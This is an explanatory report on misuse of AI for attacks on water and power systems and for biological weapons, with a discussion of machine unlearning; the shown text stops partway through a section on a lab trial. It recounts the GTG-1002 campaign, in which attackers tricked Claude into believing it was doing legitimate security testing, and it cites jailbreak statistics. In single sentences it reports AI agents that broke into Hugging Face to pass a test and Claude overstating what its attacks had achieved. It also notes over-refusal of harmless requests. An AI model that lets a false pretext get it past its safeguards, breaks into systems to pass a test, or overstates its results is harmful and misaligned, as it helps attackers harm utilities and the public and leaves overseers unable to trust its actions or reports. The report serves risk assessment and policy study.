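# Misuse of advanced AI for infrastructure attacks and weapon design, and machine unlearning as an emergency measure

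## What is AI misuse, and how does a model come to hold dangerous knowledge?

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. It ranges from fraud and faked images to attacks on critical infrastructure, such as water and power supply, and the development of biological or chemical weapons. The concern is mostly about general-purpose AI systems like ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text and other data and can then do many different tasks, such as writing computer code and answering biology questions. Almost a billion people use such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Much knowledge in biology and computer security is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends.

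Machine unlearning is one proposed remedy. It alters a trained model so that the model loses chosen data, knowledge or skills without full retraining. If someone finds a dangerous ability in a model already in use, whether unlearning could work as an emergency measure depends a good deal on how the model acquired that ability and in what form it holds it.

### Misuse, accidents and agents acting on their own

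Researchers classify AI harms partly by who, if anyone, intended them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure. Its example of a mistake is an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Either could cause a blackout. Ordinary testing and safety engineering do a lot to prevent mistakes, but they are less effective against misuse because the user is looking for ways around them.

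Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was not misuse, because no one had ordered the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass a test.

These categories can overlap. Shah and colleagues point out that a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person. Their phrase about the developer's wishes also leaves out developers who build a system to do harm, but the broader definition at the start of this section includes them.

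Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that progress on misalignment may make misuse worse. A system that reliably pursues the goals people give it will also pursue bad ones, and they think that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Their argument concerns future systems of general intelligence, and they allow that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. The basic point still applies to an ordinary chatbot, because obeying its user does not prevent that user from misusing it.

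### Who the misusers are and what they lack

An attack or a weapon takes knowledge, practical skill, labour, materials and access to the target. What an AI system adds depends on which of these a person lacks.

A novice acting alone lacks nearly everything needed to build a weapon. A chatbot can supply knowledge in plain words, tailored to the novice's questions, and some of the practical know-how that people normally learn only by doing the work. It cannot supply equipment or regulated materials. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue that obtaining these and carrying out complex procedures are still significant obstacles for novices. It remains difficult to assess how much the material barriers hold them back.

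A skilled criminal group, by contrast, may be very good at breaking into office networks but know little about operational technology, the computers and controllers that run pumps and breakers. It also has a limited number of people, so the extra labour from an AI agent that does routine work at any hour may matter more to it than any fact the model could provide. The same survey finds that criminal groups and attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

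A state has scientists, laboratories and lawful ways to buy materials, so it gains little from a chatbot that explains textbook material. AI may help it work faster or on many targets at once, but what a state most often lacks is access to well-defended targets. Outsiders can say less about states than about any other actor because much of the relevant evidence is classified.

Experts disagree about whether AI mainly makes capable attackers more efficient or enables attacks by people who could not have carried them out before. The answer affects how much unlearning can help, because removing knowledge from a model most hinders people who cannot get it elsewhere and does very little to stop a government with its own archive.

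### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other tools open to them. In an invented example, 100 people use a chatbot to help them repair a washing machine, and 80 succeed. Another 100 people use a search engine, repair videos and the manual, and 74 succeed. The uplift is six people in a hundred. If the second group had worked with no help and only 20 had succeeded, the same chatbot would seem to have an uplift of 60 in a hundred. A study can therefore produce very different results for the same chatbot depending on what the comparison group is allowed to use.

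*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers drop the loose label "human uplift study" and name the AI system, the outcome, the participants and the comparison. Uplift is also hard to measure when the task is easy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the volunteers without an AI system mostly completed the protocol anyway, which left little room for AI to improve the results. A small measured uplift on such a task is weak evidence about harder tasks.

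The risk a new model appears to add also depends on which year's tools count as the baseline. If each model is compared only with the one before it, every step can look harmless while the total risk grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this problem for successive releases of models whose weights anyone can download.

### How training puts knowledge into a model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are very large calculations. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The model's weights are the numbers that determine the result. Before training, they are essentially random, so the output is gibberish.

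Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The training software gives the model the beginning of a passage of text and compares its prediction with the actual next word. It then adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct word more probable. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples from across the internet, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing almost any kind of text.

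A language model picks up facts by learning to predict the next word in its training text, without anyone entering them by hand. It predicts thousands of passages about bread and beer more accurately once its weights capture something about what yeast does to sugar, so training pushes the weights that way. Models learn from microbiology papers, engineering manuals and discussions of software flaws by the same process, and they acquire dangerous knowledge mostly as a by-product of useful knowledge.

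A model can also come to hold dangerous knowledge without training on a dangerous document. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may combine individually harmless pieces of information into something harmful. This complicates any plan to remove hazardous knowledge, since there may be no clear list of what to remove.

A base model makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with five more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps, just as the earlier training did. Some of the data consists of good answers written out in full, and some consists of human ratings, which developers use to make the model more likely to give the kinds of answer people prefer.

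Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples that pair harmful requests with replies that decline to help. As a result, mainstream chatbots politely refuse most people who ask for something plainly dangerous. The training also causes models to sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### What a refusal leaves in place

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it, and they class refusal training and training on human ratings mainly as suppression. Refusal training rewards a model for refusing certain kinds of request. The model can learn to do this while still retaining the chemistry knowledge it gained in pretraining.

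Two lines of evidence support them. One comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, each of which made a model break its developer's rules. Developers train models to resist the attacks they learn of, but people find new ones. The attacks' success rate has been falling but remains fairly high.

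The other line of evidence seems to me the more telling kind, because it concerns the weights directly.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training. So few examples cannot teach a model a science, so if the model then answers dangerous questions it had refused, it already had the knowledge.

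A refusal is weak evidence for or against a model having dangerous knowledge, because it looks the same whether the model has a correct answer, a wrong one or none.

### Why nobody can delete a fact like a file

Erasing a file from a disk leaves the other files alone, but a fact in a neural network has no separate address where it can be erased. Suppose a toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and answers one question with *a* + *b* and another with *a* − *b*. If the right answers are 3 and 1, training settles on *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and both answers depend on both weights. Setting *a* to zero to erase the first answer changes it from 3 to 1, but also changes the second, harmless answer from 1 to −1, which is wrong.

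This example does have a clean solution, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5, which makes the first answer 0 and keeps the second at 1. Finding it required changing both weights together and knowing exactly how each answer depends on them. No one knows this for the billions of weights in a large model.

The toy example exaggerates in one respect, because researchers can identify parts of a real network that are strongly associated with particular knowledge, and Barez and colleagues list methods that edit or remove those parts. But the same parts are often used for harmless knowledge too, a problem called entanglement. Barez and colleagues also raise a related privacy problem. Deleting a person's record from a company's database does not delete what a model memorised from it, and existing checks can establish only with some probability that the memorised information is gone.

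### Served models and open-weight models

A developer's options for dealing with dangerous knowledge also depend on who has the weights. A served model stays on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, add a safety classifier (a separate, smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests or answers) and replace the model for everyone at once.

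A developer's control over a served model is incomplete. Some developers let customers fine-tune the model, which Tse and colleagues warn can override its safeguards. Anyone who stole the weights would be entirely outside the developer's control, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Publishing the weights lets researchers examine the model, hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and speakers of small languages adapt it to their needs. But publication is irreversible. Removing a model from a hosting site hinders casual users but doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. The developer cannot see what people do with those copies or make anyone install a correction.

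Altering the largest open-weight models still takes expertise and a lot of computing power, but this may not keep novices out. Tse and colleagues explain that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Their warning is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, is a Chinese developer that itself publishes weights. Tse and colleagues describe a more cautious route for GLM-5.3, whose weights became public only after vetted security partners had evaluated the model and the safety evaluations were complete.

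Filters and account bans sit outside the model, so they don't work once someone downloads the model and runs it themselves. Removing the dangerous capability itself would avoid this weakness. Shah and colleagues call this the ideal, but say it has so far proved technically hard to achieve and might rule out too many beneficial uses.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove a chosen body of dangerous knowledge from a model after training, by changing its weights. Can a developer do this so that neither a jailbreak nor further training brings the knowledge back, while leaving useful knowledge intact?

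## How much does AI help people attack water, power and other infrastructure?

An attack on a water or power company usually has three stages. First, the attackers get into the office systems, often with a stolen password or a deceptive email. Next, they look for a way into the operational technology (OT), which a well-run utility keeps on a separate network with few connections to the rest. Finally, they have to make the pumps, valves or breakers do something harmful.

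Investigators have found attackers using AI for much of the work in the first stage and some of it in the second. Nobody has publicly established that AI has helped an attacker cause physical damage, but laboratory tests suggest that current models could.

### Why physical damage is the hard part

Office networks are similar enough that someone who has learned to move through one company's computers can use most of the same skills at another. Industrial plants differ in their machines, their wiring and the programs on their programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off. An attacker can easily send a command to a PLC, but it is hard to know which commands would damage a particular plant and whether a safety device or an alert operator would prevent the damage.

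*What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) argues that attackers are held back by a lack of know-how, based on a review of about forty industrial incidents by the security company Kaspersky. In one of them, an intruder who understood refrigeration wrecked the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. The makers of ZionSiphon, malicious software aimed at Israeli water and desalination plants, were less capable. A mistake in their code made the program delete itself before it did anything, and they had never finished the part that was supposed to affect the plant. Kaspersky's researchers described many such attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

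The same article cites the network company Cato Networks, which counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices in 70 countries during three months of late 2025. All the attempts to change anything came from a single machine.

Even a clumsy, failed attack may interrupt a service, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, as Infobae explains in *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026). For the same reason, operators are slow to test and update these systems, so old weaknesses remain for years.

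### Two attacks from before AI

The attacks on Ukraine's power grid give an idea of how much preparation all three stages used to take, even for a skilled state team, and how short the resulting outages were. In December 2015, a team that the United States later identified as Russian military intelligence cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies. The attackers had entered the companies' office networks months earlier and studied how they ran their grids. Crews restored the power within hours, partly by driving to substations and switching equipment by hand. A year later, the same team used purpose-built software to black out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

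The attack on the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023 was much simpler. A group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies tie to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, took over a controller at a pumping station and put an anti-Israel message on its screen. Staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. The controller was reachable from the internet and probably still had its factory password, so the attackers did not have to get through an office network. They also did not need to know how a waterworks runs.

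An attack like the one on Aliquippa was already so easy that AI could add little to any single attempt, although it might let a group make many more attempts. AI could help much more with harder attacks like those in Ukraine.

### The Monterrey water utility

The best-documented case of AI in an attack on a utility comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the intrusion at Monterrey's water and drainage utility. *AI in the Breach* describes what Dragos found in more than 350 artefacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

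The attacker used two commercial AI services, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Claude did most of the technical work. It planned the intrusion, wrote the tools, and rewrote them when something failed. The GPT models processed the stolen data and produced structured summaries in Spanish. Claude wrote all of the main tool, a 17,000-line script with 49 modules, using only publicly known techniques. A separate tool for controlling the compromised computers went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. According to Dragos, AI reduced days or weeks of such work to hours.

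After getting into the utility's office network in January 2026, the attacker asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server connecting that network to the utility's industrial systems, which the attacker had not set out to target. It identified what the server was without any hint and rated it a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and ran an automated attempt to guess the password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the industrial systems.

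Dragos also judges that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, but make it easier for someone already inside the office network to notice those systems.

There is little doubt that AI wrote most of the tools, because the evidence is recovered attack material. In *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had banned the accounts and that this kind of analysis is dual-use.

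Two other claims rest on inference. Dragos concludes that the attacker knew little about OT because nothing in the material showed such knowledge, which is reasonable but not conclusive. Dragos also estimated the time saved by comparing the intrusion with how long such work usually takes, since nobody ran the same attack without AI.

Help Net Security goes further, arguing that a model that can spot an industrial gateway and explain its importance supplies exactly the knowledge that attackers have lacked. This seems too strong, because by the article's own argument the scarce knowledge is how to damage a particular process, such as a refrigeration cycle. Claude found a gateway and roughly understood what it gave access to, which is help with the second stage. The attack ended before anyone could learn whether Claude could have helped with the third.

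### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Anthropic had described a more automated operation in November 2025. According to its report, a group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors the group. The attackers persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

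Claude ran on Anthropic's servers, so the company could see what the attackers asked for and what the model did. The 80 to 90% is Anthropic's own estimate, and some outside researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for anyone to check it. Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results, for instance by claiming to have found passwords that did not work. This slowed the attackers down because a person had to verify the results.

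This was spying, and Anthropic did not report any attempt to affect physical equipment, even at the chemical companies. The campaign is relevant to infrastructure because a utility's office network is much like any other organization's. If an AI agent can do most of the work of breaking into a bank, it can probably do most of the first stage of an attack on a power company.

### AI-written scripts for industrial controllers

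In August 2026, five US agencies warned in a joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), that attackers were using AI-written scripts to target industrial controllers widely used in factories, power companies and waterworks. The attackers look for poorly protected controllers that are exposed to the internet. Their scripts, which AI wrote from public information, pass for ordinary monitoring software.

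The agencies state as fact that the attackers have been reading data from controllers and writing data to them, but they only "assess" that this activity is "likely" preparation, in which the attackers test their tools and study their targets so that they can cause disruption later. The advisory attributes no outage or damage to these scripts.

The agencies also say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such tools. They give no measurement of the reduction and don't explain how they know AI wrote the scripts. They may well have evidence they cannot publish, but outsiders have to take the claim on trust.

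Some press coverage went further than the agencies did. In *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, TechRadar said the malware was being used to hit US infrastructure at an unprecedented scale. The same article mentions a July 2026 attack on the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, which showed signs of Iranian involvement. The article does not link AI to the Minnesota attack, though readers could easily assume a connection.

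### What is known about CyberAv3ngers

The group from the Aliquippa case has become more dangerous since 2023. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed its campaign against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (Unit 42, 2026) describes how the group moved from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. The group still depends on controllers that their owners have left open to the internet.

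The evidence on the group's use of AI comes mainly from another security company, Recorded Future. OpenAI had already banned accounts in October 2024 that it linked to CyberAv3ngers, whose members had asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment and used it to help write scripts. Two years later, Recorded Future found signs of more organised use. According to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026), the company found servers, likely used by the group, with a set-up for software that gives access to several AI models through one interface, along with chat applications for Persian speakers. Other servers in the group's network were communicating with infrastructure that hosts Claude.

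This is good evidence that the group has AI tools, but it shows very little about how the group uses them. Recorded Future stressed that it had not confirmed any specific misuse of Claude.

The uncertainty matters because of what happened in France on 11 and 12 October 2026. Attackers changed settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops, causing fires, damaged equipment and food losses that IntelFusions puts in the tens of millions of euros. The French government blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of the Revolutionary Guard. Recorded Future thinks CyberAv3ngers probably belongs to part of that unit.

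These findings do not establish a first destructive attack with AI's help. Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, notes that Recorded Future has not independently tied the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks or determined whether AI played a part in them. She also cites an Israeli incident responder who said that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers quickly learn how to manipulate refrigeration equipment. If he is right, AI has already helped with the third stage, but this is one investigator's impression, and the evidence behind it isn't public.

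Several other attacks in 2026 did physical harm, but nobody has publicly attributed any of them to AI (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, 2026). Over about six months, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days.

### What models can do in controlled tests

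Known incidents include only the attacks that someone tried and investigators found. Tests can show what a model is able to do, though they are somewhat less realistic. To run such tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built two simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. An AI agent has to combine many different skills in the right order, because each step makes the next one possible.

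In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. The best single attempt reached step 22. The models did much worse on the industrial range, where the newest averaged between one and two of the seven steps.

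The institute also varied how much computing each model could use during an attempt. Each tenfold increase improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no sign of the gains levelling off. An attacker who can pay for more computing can therefore get further with the same model, without needing more skill.

These figures are already out of date. In April 2026, the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps of the corporate range in three of ten attempts. Unlike a well-defended company, the ranges had nobody watching for intruders and responding to them, which made them easier to attack.

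#### Booz Allen's factory

Engineers at the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. Help Net Security reports that the models achieved all eight of the attack objectives they were set, although they were told only the boundaries of the network and had no engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. In one run, a model reached the control systems a little over 16 minutes after breaking through the outer defences. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

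Defences slowed the models down. Security software flagged some of their activity, and one controller rejected a command at first, but the models often found another way. A skilled engineer could have done most of what they did, though several specialists would have needed days to do it.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can help with the third stage, though moving a robotic arm is easier than seriously damaging a plant full of safety devices. The test also required a person to approve any physical action before the model took it. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has an interest in striking results. The number of objectives reached also doesn't show how reliably a model would reach them again.

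#### The Frenos planning study

In October 2026, the industrial security company Frenos published a larger study on a narrower question, whether a model can plan an attack on a water or power system if it has the necessary facts. Frenos ran 16,980 tests on ten models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the tests were 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 runs in a simulator.

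For each plan, Frenos supplied information about the target, the access the attacker already had, the actions available and the goal. The model had to put the steps in a workable order, and the researchers then checked whether the plan would have reached its goal in the simulation.

The headline figure of about 90% has caused some confusion because reports also give success rates between 17.9 and 31.9%. These figures belong to different models, as the breakdown in Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* shows. They do not mean that models wrote workable plans 90% of the time and that only a fifth to a third of the plans fully succeeded.

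| Models | Share of planning attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9%, 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8%, 17.9% |
| Best non-US open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Half of the frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) in the study failed most of their attempts, so it is misleading to say that leading AI models succeed 90% of the time. Frenos did not name the models, which makes the gap between them hard to interpret, because a low score may reflect refusals as well as poor planning.

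Frenos also distinguished coverage, the share of attack routes on which a model succeeded at least once, from consistency, the share of all attempts that succeeded. If a model tries each of ten routes five times and succeeds once on every route, its coverage is 100% but its consistency is only 20%. High coverage may be enough for an attacker who can check plans in a simulator, but someone who gets one attempt at a real plant needs consistency.

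The study did not test whether a model could find a target, break in or carry out its plan. Yeni Şafak reports that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Collecting the facts that Frenos supplied would be a large part of the work in a real attack.

#### Comparing people with and without AI

None of these tests measures uplift, because none compares people who have AI with people who don't. RAND, an American research organisation, made that comparison in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. It recruited participants at several skill levels, gave half of them AI tools and put the other half in control groups without AI. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025.

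The differences between the groups in completing any of three attacks from start to finish were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. AI may still have helped, since a study can easily miss a moderate effect if few people in either group finish the task. This is the most direct evidence available on uplift, and it is much less alarming than the incident reports.

This gap is probably partly due to the age of the models in the study, which are more than a year old and much weaker than the newest ones. How people use AI also matters. An assistant that answers a participant's questions still leaves most of the work to the participant, whereas the attackers in Mexico had Claude write and repair nearly all of their tools over several weeks.

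### Faster attackers or a new kind of attacker?

Security specialists disagree about whether AI mainly speeds up known methods against weak defences or lets people carry out attacks they couldn't have carried out before.

Most of the detailed investigations, including that of the Monterrey case, support the first view. Ankura (2026), a consulting firm, summarised two intrusions from the middle of 2026 that did not involve industrial systems. In one, the attacker went from first access to broad control of a large cloud network in about 72 hours. AI helped both attackers link familiar steps more quickly, but neither used new malicious software or a previously unknown flaw.

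The targets are often so weak that attackers hardly need AI's help. The Iranian groups have been getting into controllers that anyone on the internet could reach, which suggests that disconnecting exposed controllers would prevent more harm than any change to an AI model. Politics may also explain more of the recent increase in attacks than technology does. Sean Tufts of the industrial security company Claroty told Sabin that the Iranians had "taken the gloves off" during the war with the United States.

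The main evidence for a new kind of attacker is ARTEX, a free AI agent that carries out break-ins largely on its own. In a November 2026 alert, the FBI warned that people with minimal technical skill can use ARTEX to attack many targets at once, and that some intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours (reported in The Vanguard USA, *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*). Energy companies were among the targets. *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) calls intrusions of this type a new paradigm.

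The number of servers running ARTEX nearly doubled from 1,506 on 21 October to 2,978 on 19 November, according to Recorded Future's count in IntelFusions. The count doesn't measure attacks, and some of the servers may belong to people testing their own systems. Only about one in six stayed online for a whole month.

ARTEX seems to let less skilled people break into ordinary networks, which supports the second view for the first stage. So far there is no public case of an ARTEX user affecting physical equipment. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* quotes Rahul Powar, who runs the security firm Red Sift, as saying that AI is lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero". He was commenting on the Monterrey attack, which a reasonably good password stopped.

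A better argument for the second view is that AI may be making scarce knowledge of industrial processes easier to get. Claroty told Sabin that AI had recreated six months of its manual research on a brand of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. If attackers can do the same, the scarcity of this knowledge will stop protecting plants. But Claroty's researchers had already done the work, so they knew what to ask for and could tell right answers from wrong ones, which a novice can't do. The result is therefore better evidence of how AI helps a skilled team than of how it helps a novice.

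On balance, the first view describes the known attacks better, but the second may describe future ones, given how quickly the test results have improved. The two views are also closer than they sound. A small waterworks with no security staff was safe partly because few capable attackers had time for it. If AI gives them that time, the waterworks is in danger even if no new kind of attacker appears.

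These cases also show why cyberattacks would be an awkward target for machine unlearning. The skills Claude used in Monterrey were largely those of a good programmer and network administrator, which defenders also need. When it lacked a fact about the utility's equipment, it looked it up in the manufacturer's documentation, so removing such facts from its weights would not have stopped it. Many attackers also use models that no cautious developer controls. The Vanguard USA reports that the FBI found ARTEX users mostly run Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's low-cost Flash models, partly because these have few visible safeguards. If an American developer removed a dangerous skill from its own model, those attackers would still have the tools they use now.

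## How much does AI help people make biological or chemical weapons?

A person can carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers, but making a biological or chemical weapon takes laboratory work. How much a chatbot can help therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in knowing what to do rather than in doing it.

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that AI has helped anyone make a biological or chemical weapon. In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI models from mid-2025 did not clearly affect whether beginners could finish the work. But models have improved since then, and Anthropic no longer rules out that its newest models could help a skilled scientist do dangerous research. Nearly all the published studies are about biology, so much less is known about chemical weapons.

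### From intention to a weapon

Making and using a biological or chemical weapon involves four broad stages: planning, acquisition, production and delivery. Written advice matters most in planning, which mostly involves reading and choosing. It may also help people work out what to acquire, but they still need money, a laboratory and willing suppliers, and some companies that sell DNA check their customers' orders. Production depends mainly on equipment and practical skill, though an adviser who can explain why an experiment failed would also help. Delivery is an engineering problem that requires physical testing. A University of Cambridge analysis calls the move from design to the physical world a significant pinch point.

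Resources alone do not guarantee success. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to make both biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s. Its biological attacks failed, but its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

Few people want to carry out a biological or chemical attack, and those who do rarely have the skills. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the fear that widespread access to AI could shrink this gap between motivation and ability.

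Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, uses simple arithmetic to explain why the gap between planning and building may be hard to close. If a project has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is less than 1%. Help with a few steps doesn't raise that chance much. If AI made one of the seven certain to succeed, the overall chance would still be about 1.6%.

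If AI helps a little with every step, raising the chance of success at each from 50% to 70%, the same arithmetic gives an overall chance of about 8%, roughly ten times what it was. The calculation also understates the chance that a real project succeeds, because people can repeat a step that fails, and someone who is good at one step is probably good at others. So Olvera's argument is strong if AI helps only with planning, but much weaker if it also helps with laboratory work.

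### The argument from hands-on skill

Sceptics argue that AI doesn't help much with laboratory work, because that work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people cannot fully put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing many times themselves. A student can need more than 50 attempts just to move a small amount of liquid accurately. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, so if instructions were enough, there would presumably have been many more attacks.

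In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports this argument with the history of the Soviet weapons programme. One institute designed a biological weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments, and the whole effort took five.

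These were professionals with state support. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that much of the necessary knowledge is spread across teams and organisations, so no individual has all of it, and that secret programmes learn slowly because they have to hide. She also doubts that AI can fix a beginner's mistakes, since a beginner can't tell whether the advice is right.

The Soviet case shows that written instructions were not enough. It is weaker evidence about how much an AI model helps, because a model can answer questions at any hour and examine a photograph of a failed experiment. Researchers have to study beginners working in a laboratory to measure that help.

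### A trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory biology (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running.

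Participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and did not tell them which materials to choose.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

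A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The trial was imprecise because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the organisation that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

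Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The researchers added this analysis afterwards because completion rates were so low, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. It still suggests that AI probably helped a little.

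Other results point the same way. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

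Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Before seeing the results, they predicted on average that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks.

The trial also left out much of what a real project would involve. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous process. So even the nine people who completed the core tasks did not show they could do the whole job alone.

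### Why the AI group did not do better

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, stopped the AI group. Their team, from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, went through the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

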